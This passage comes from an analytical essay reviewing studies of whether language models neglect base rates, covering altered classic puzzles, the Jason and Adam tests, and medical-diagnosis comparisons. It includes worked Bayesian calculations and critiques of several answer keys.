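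The models might have taken the change for a typing error and solved the problem they thought was intended. To test this, the researchers told the models that the problems were correct and to follow the wording literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41% but R1's only to 26%, so mistaking changes for typing errors can explain only part of the drop. The researchers had also chosen originals that leading models could already solve, which makes some drop likely, though hardly one this large. Only ten of the pairs concern probability or combinatorics, so the scores provide little direct evidence about base rates.

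Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar drop in accuracy between 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. These puzzles are not base-rate problems either. The leading models solved nearly all the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%.

The two studies had different results on whether extended reasoning helps. In Yan and colleagues' tests, reasoning models did no better on altered problems than the best of the other models. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' tests, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. The puzzles differed and o3 is newer than o1, so either could explain the different results. But the second result suggests that a model that starts from a familiar solution can sometimes detect that it doesn't fit.

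### Base-rate problems in disguise

The altered problems closest to base-rate problems are in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* by Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026). They tested eight models released by mid-2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a chain of thought. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises but 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. GPT-5.4 with a chain of thought had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 84%.

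The 20 problems appear in a companion paper, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability*, and at least three of them depend on a base rate:

- **The fruit market.** A basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colors apart by touch 85% of the time picks one at random and says that it is green. This is the taxicab problem in disguise. The prior odds of 6 to 54, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 85/15, give odds of 17 to 27, or a probability of about 39%.
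- **The trick coin.** One of 10,000 coins always lands heads. Someone picks nine coins at random and tosses each ten times, and every toss is heads. The probability that the trick coin is among the nine is still only 48%. Eight fair coins must have had an astonishing run either way, so the evidence favors the trick coin only by the 1,024 to 1 that the ninth coin supplies, against prior odds of 9 to 9,991.
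- **The bus strike.** Buses come every ten minutes on average, at random intervals, and there is a strike on 1% of days. After an hour without a bus, the probability of a strike is about 80%. The reader must then use this to work out the expected wait.

Avena and colleagues report no separate scores for these three problems. The 59% also covers dice games, coin sequences and other problems that are hard for different reasons, so it doesn't measure how well models handle base rates.

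A more direct comparison used well-known paradoxes and disguised versions with the same mathematics. Models solved nearly all the classic versions, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. Some of the stronger models still identified the original paradox, so the drop may understate how much familiar wording helps.

One altered problem reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant who wants a car picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that he knows hides no car, and the contestant does better by switching. In the new version, one door hides a car, one hides an ordinary sheep, and one hides a special sheep that the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors and reveals the ordinary sheep. He would always do this if the contestant had picked the special sheep, would do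 it half the time if the contestant had picked the car, and couldn't do it if the contestant had picked the ordinary sheep. The contestant therefore has the special sheep with probability 2/3 and should stay.

Several models answered "switch", which is the answer expected from either recall or a learned procedure. This is good evidence that those replies did not come from sound reasoning about the new problem. However, the problem doesn't test base-rate neglect, because all three doors start out equally likely.

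For current models, the best evidence on close variants comes from Kelly and colleagues, who grouped 544 elementary questions into families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as one question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across a family. A model that gets each of four questions right 97% of the time will get all four right 89% of the time (0.97⁴) if its mistakes are independent. Occasional slips could therefore cause most of the drop, even if the wording had no effect. The questions are only loosely comparable to written base-rate problems, because they test skills such as counting objects and identifying colors, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in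 visual perception.

### Other reasons for failing an altered problem

A model that solves a famous problem and fails an altered one has not necessarily memorized the original. The altered problem may be harder, or its intended answer may be open to dispute. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' riddles, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur, and the reader must say which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The intended answer is presumably that the dog is bald, but a careful reasoner could object to both answers. One of Avena and colleagues' problems says that a witness "saw that one of the two plants was a petunia". The answer is 1/2 if the witness happened to see one plant and it was a petunia, but about 1/3 if he learned only that at least one of the two was.

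A capable reasoner can also overlook a change. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, people gave the tempting answer to 64% of the semantic illusions. Research assistants had just written the questions, so people can't have memorized the answers. They read quickly and assumed that the questions made sense. A model could likewise solve an original problem by reasoning and then misread the altered one. A model applying a learned procedure would fail in the same way without remembering the particular problem.

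The specific wrong answer a model gives is often more informative than the fact that it failed. If 30% of the cabs are Blue, an answer of 80% is the human-like error, while 41% would be strong evidence of recall, because no obvious calculation with the new numbers produces it.

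## Problems that leave out some of the numbers

An altered taxicab problem still contains every number needed for the calculation. Most real questions leave some out, so whoever answers them has to judge, for example, how typical a set of symptoms is of a disease. To test how models handle missing numbers, Li and Rui gave them problems with all the numbers, with only the base rate, and with no numbers in July and August 2024.

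### Problems with every number

In the first test, fifteen models answered sixteen probability questions, several of which were versions of the taxicab problem. In one, 85% of a city's people are shorter than 185 cm, and a witness who judges height correctly 80% of the time says that an attacker was at least that tall. The probability that the witness is right is 41%. The five leading models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large) gave this answer in 96% of their replies, and the six smallest or oldest models gave it in 11%.

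The new story kept the old numbers, so a model could still have recalled the 41%. A more revealing variant adds a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says that the attacker was shorter than 185 cm. Li and Rui again list 41% as the correct answer, which seems to be a mistake because it leaves out the second witness. If the witnesses err independently, the odds are 15/85 × 80/20 × 30/70, or about 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. A model that combined the two reports correctly would have been marked wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest on this question by answering close to 41% in 82% of its replies, which looks more like recall or a fixed procedure than reasoning about both witnesses.

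In another variant, there are as many tall people as short people, but 85% of such attackers are short. People tend to find this kind of version easier, but the leading models' score fell to 75%, so the models probably had trouble for a different reason than people do.

### Problems with only the base rate

The second test resembles the engineer-lawyer problem. In the scenario, psychologists have written descriptions of 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities. The model reads one description, supposedly chosen at random, and gives the probability that its subject, a man named Jason, is a computer scientist. A separate prompt swaps the two numbers.

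As with Jack, the model has to judge the description's likelihood ratio, D, but D cancels out when the two answers are compared. The posterior odds should be 3 × D with 75 computer scientists and D/3 with 25:

3D / (D/3) = 9

The odds should therefore be nine times higher with 75 computer scientists than with 25.

Li and Rui wrote three descriptions of Jason. In the uninformative one, he is 30, married, able, motivated and well liked, much like Kahneman and Tversky's Dick. In the computer science one, he is careful and conservative and likes coding and mathematical puzzles. In the humanities one, he is creative, emotional and not very technical. The table shows the ratio of the odds for each description and the average answers for the computer science one.

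| | Uninformative: ratio | Computer science: high base rate | Computer science: low base rate | Computer science: ratio | Humanities: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 78% | 74% | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 82% | 79% | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 76% | 65% | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 89% | 76% | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 84% | 77% | 1.62 | 1.00 |
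| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 88% | 83% | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| People | 2.25 | 81% | 67% | 2.02 | 1.99 |

The figures for people come from Kahneman and Tversky's experiment and later repetitions. Those experiments used base rates of 70% and 30%, so their correct ratio is 5.44 instead of 9.

Four of the six models came very close to nine with the uninformative description. They only had to repeat the base rate in the prompt, which required no calculation. Mistral Large answered 75% and 50%, and people also typically answered 50% for Dick.

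With the other two descriptions, the base rate hardly affected the answers. When 75 of the professors were computer scientists, GPT-4o gave Jason a 78% chance of being one, which is equivalent to odds of 78/22, or 3.55. Dividing by nine gives 0.39, so its answer with 25 computer scientists should have been about 28%, but it was 74%. If the 74% was right, the first answer should have been 96%. For the same description, the 78% implies a D of about 1.2, which would make the description almost no evidence at all, while the 74% implies a D of about 8.5.

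A fair comparison with people has to account for the different base rates. On a logarithmic scale, people's odds moved about 40% of the distance they should have, for both the computer science and the humanities descriptions. GPT-4o's odds moved 10% for the computer science description and 2% for the humanities one. Gemini came closest to people on the computer science description, at 43%, but its odds moved only 11% on the humanities one. These models therefore mostly neglected the base rate more than people do.

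Three of the same models did far better on Bini and colleagues' engineer-lawyer question, which puts both base rates in one prompt. Li and Rui's separate prompts are closer to ordinary use, in which someone asks about a single case.

### One word in the question

Li and Rui originally asked the model to "indicate" its probability. When they changed this to "compute", GPT-4o's answers for the computer science description became 95% and 67%, an odds ratio of about 10. For the humanities description they became 41% and 8%, an odds ratio of 8.5. Changing "probability" to "posterior probability", or just "posterior", worked about as well.

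GPT-4o still had to estimate how well the description fitted. Its estimates were now consistent, since both of its new answers for the computer science description imply that D is about 6. So it could combine a base rate with a description, but the original wording didn't lead it to do so.

This fits the idea that familiar wording triggers a learned procedure, since "posterior" is a textbook word. But Li and Rui report that the new wording worked by making the model go through Bayes' rule step by step, so the steps may matter more than the word. A test that kept "indicate" but asked for written steps would help separate the two explanations. If the steps matter more, current models that write them unprompted should do much better on the original question, and GPT-4o's ratio of 1.25 would be a poor guide to their performance.

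### Problems with no numbers

The third test resembles the Tom W. problem. It describes Adam, a quiet, intelligent graduate student who likes puzzles, understands abstract ideas and loves plants and animals. Five models estimated what share of American graduate students studied agricultural and veterinary science, business administration, and computer science. In other prompts, they estimated how likely Adam was to be in each field and how similar he was to its students.

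Li and Rui wrote the sketch to fit agricultural and veterinary science, the rarest of the three fields. All five models ranked it as Adam's most likely field. Their probabilities for Adam correlated negatively with their own base rates (−0.88 to −0.95) and positively with similarity (0.90 to 0.98). The students in Kahneman and Tversky's Tom W. study showed the same pattern.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each is calculated from twelve numbers, but those numbers cover only three fields, each asked about in four ways. The sketch also suits the rarest field, so if it was strong enough evidence, even someone who used the base rates properly could produce a negative correlation.

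When asked about all three fields together, GPT-4o estimated that 4% of students were in agricultural and veterinary science and gave Adam a 62% chance of being one of them. That raises the odds from 0.042 to 1.63, so the sketch would have to be about 39 times as probable for a student in that field as for other students. That ratio seems too high, though not absurd, for a sketch of a man who also likes puzzles and abstract ideas.

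Li and Rui tried to settle the matter by asking the models for the likelihoods. The answers gave ratios close to 1, which implied that the sketch was hardly evidence. But GPT-4o's likelihoods contradict each other. In one prompt, it gave the sketch a probability of 75% for students outside agricultural and veterinary science, who are nearly all students. In another, it gave 15% for students outside business, who are more than four-fifths of the total. The first answer implies that about 75% of all graduate students fit the sketch, and the second implies that about 16% do. These estimates are too inconsistent to establish how informative the sketch was, so the Jason test is better evidence of base-rate neglect.

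Changing the prompt also helped less than it had with Jason. Li and Rui told GPT-4o to use Bayes' rule in four increasingly forceful ways, and only the last made it calculate step by step. It then put the share of students in agricultural and veterinary science at anywhere from 10% to 30%, although it had said 2% to 4% when asked directly. Using 20% instead of 3% makes the prior odds about eight times as high. The model used a base rate but recalled the wrong one, which is a different failure from base-rate neglect. Li and Rui sensibly recommend putting base rates in the prompt.

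### A conjecture about training

Li and Rui end with a conjecture about why the models answer in two such different ways. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, on pairs of replies in which human raters preferred one to the other. They then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns by making this quantity small:

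loss = −log σ(score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. Li and Rui argue that this teaches a model to notice the features that distinguish one example from another and to ignore how common each kind of example is. The model would then judge by resemblance. They attribute the Bayesian answers to the many probability exercises with worked solutions in the training data.

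They did not test either half of this. I doubt that the first half follows from the formula, because how common a kind of reply is in training has little to do with how common a profession is in a problem. Raters could also prefer replies that use the base rate. A simpler possibility is that models learned to judge by stereotype from human writing. Comparing the same model before and after this training would help to decide, but every model in the study had already had some of it. The second half is more plausible, since it would explain why textbook wording made such a difference.

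### Knowing the rule and using it

*Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between the knowledge models have and the knowledge they use. Its dataset, REHEAT, contains 202 questions (49 published and 153 adapted) about six errors linked to representativeness, including base-rate neglect. The study compared these with abstract questions that have the same logic but no story.

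The base-rate problems follow the same logic as the medical-test problem, with a symptom in place of the test result. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2 understood the abstract principles of all six types but scored only 15% to 35% on the stories. A hint to use that knowledge improved their answers, while asking for a chain of thought made little difference.

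The low scores don't measure base-rate neglect in particular. Most models did worse on questions like the Linda problem than on base-rate questions, which tend to contain a clue such as "far more than". The scoring was also strict, because a model asked to rank several options got credit only if the whole order was right.

In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025), Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 240 reasoning questions. They reported that the models favored personality details over base rates, even when the prompt stated the base rates. They give no separate scores for the base-rate questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

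One of the sample questions describes a group of 995 farmers and 5 doctors. One member wears a stethoscope, knows a great deal of medical vocabulary and is "an expert in medicine". According to the answer key, this person is more likely to be a farmer. But the prior odds of doctor to farmer are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199, so "doctor" is correct if the description is more than 199 times as probable for a doctor as for a farmer. If it fits half of all doctors and one farmer in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 500 and the probability that the person is a doctor is about 72%. The key therefore marks a reasonable answer wrong and gives credit to a model that ignores the description.

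Another sample question supplies the likelihood ratio, so it avoids this problem. In it, depression is three times as common among single people as among married people, and 20% of the age group is single. The odds that a person with depression is single are 20/80 × 3 = 0.75, or a probability of 43%. Someone who ignored the base rate would use odds of 3 to 1 and answer 75%.

### The doctor and the nurse

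More recent results look better for the models at first. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told either that the man had recently performed surgery or that the woman had. Each also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could apply Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates.

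Before the news about surgery, the models' median estimates of the chance that the man was the doctor were roughly 65% to 75%. Afterwards, GPT-4o's median estimate was 95% that the person who had operated was the doctor, and Claude's was 100%. Bayes' rule gave 100% in nearly every case, so both models came close.

However, the task is a weak test of whether the models used the base rate. GPT-4o put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in 99.3% of sessions, and Claude did so in every session. If nurses never perform surgery, whoever operated must be the doctor. The likelihood ratio is then infinite and the posterior is 100% whether the prior is 1% or 99%, so a model that ignored the base rate would get the same answer.

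The human participants, whose data come from a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, faced a more demanding problem. Only about a third of them put the nurses' share at zero, and the rest gave a median likelihood ratio of about 3.3. With a 70% prior that the man is the doctor, that ratio gives an 89% probability that the person who operated is the doctor if it was the man, but only 59% if it was the woman, so the base rate matters a great deal. The experiment also had versions in which the person performed CPR or gave a sponge bath. CPR would have been a better choice for the models, because both doctors and nurses perform it.

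The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a second finding. When someone said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had, both models rated that person low on accuracy and fairness. Vitali and Banaji consider this inconsistent, since the models' own estimates favored men. But if nurses never operate, both people must be doctors and the statement is false. The low accuracy rating is therefore consistent with the models' answers about nurses, though this argument doesn't cover the fairness rating.

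### Coherence without base rates

There is also evidence that the probabilities given by a newer model, GPT-5, are more consistent with one another than people's are. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) had the model take the role of each of 553 people from an earlier study. In each role, it gave 78 probabilities about which candidate would win various states in the 2020 US presidential election.

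The probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state should add up to 100%. People's totals were off by 25 percentage points on average, while GPT-5's were barely off. When judging the probability of two events happening together, people rated it higher than the probability of at least one of the events alone 58.5% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.

A model can be coherent in this way and still neglect base rates. For example, if it gives the cab an 80% chance of being Blue and a 20% chance of being Green, the probabilities add up to 100%, but the model has neglected the base rate. GPT-4o's answers about Jason would also be coherent if it gave him a 22% chance of being in the humanities in one version and 26% in the other.

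A stricter test of coherence could detect base-rate neglect, because coherent probabilities must satisfy Bayes' rule. Some of the 78 questions were suitable for such a test, such as how likely Biden was to win Michigan if Trump won Missouri. But the reported comparisons with people cover only totals and combinations with "and" or "or".

### Common and rare diseases

The available evidence on base-rate neglect in medical diagnosis is indirect. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a diagnostic system in which a language model handles the conversation and a separate program does the Bayesian calculation. The researchers tested this system and a language model alone on 49 diseases, grouped as common, medium or rare. The model alone did much worse on rare diseases, while the combined system did about equally well on all three groups.

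The researchers attribute the model's lower accuracy on rare diseases partly to the fact that common diseases appear more often in medical text, which leads the model to overestimate their probability. That would be closer to the opposite of base-rate neglect. Lower accuracy on rare diseases is also not necessarily a mistake. When the symptoms fit a common disease and a rare one equally well, the common one is more probable under Bayes' rule, so even an ideal diagnostician would miss more of the rare cases.

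The diseases in the comparison differ in symptoms as well as prevalence. Li and Rui's method would avoid this by describing the same patient twice and changing only the stated prevalence. If that prevalence rose from 1% to 10%, the odds of the disease should become 11 times as high, whatever the symptoms.
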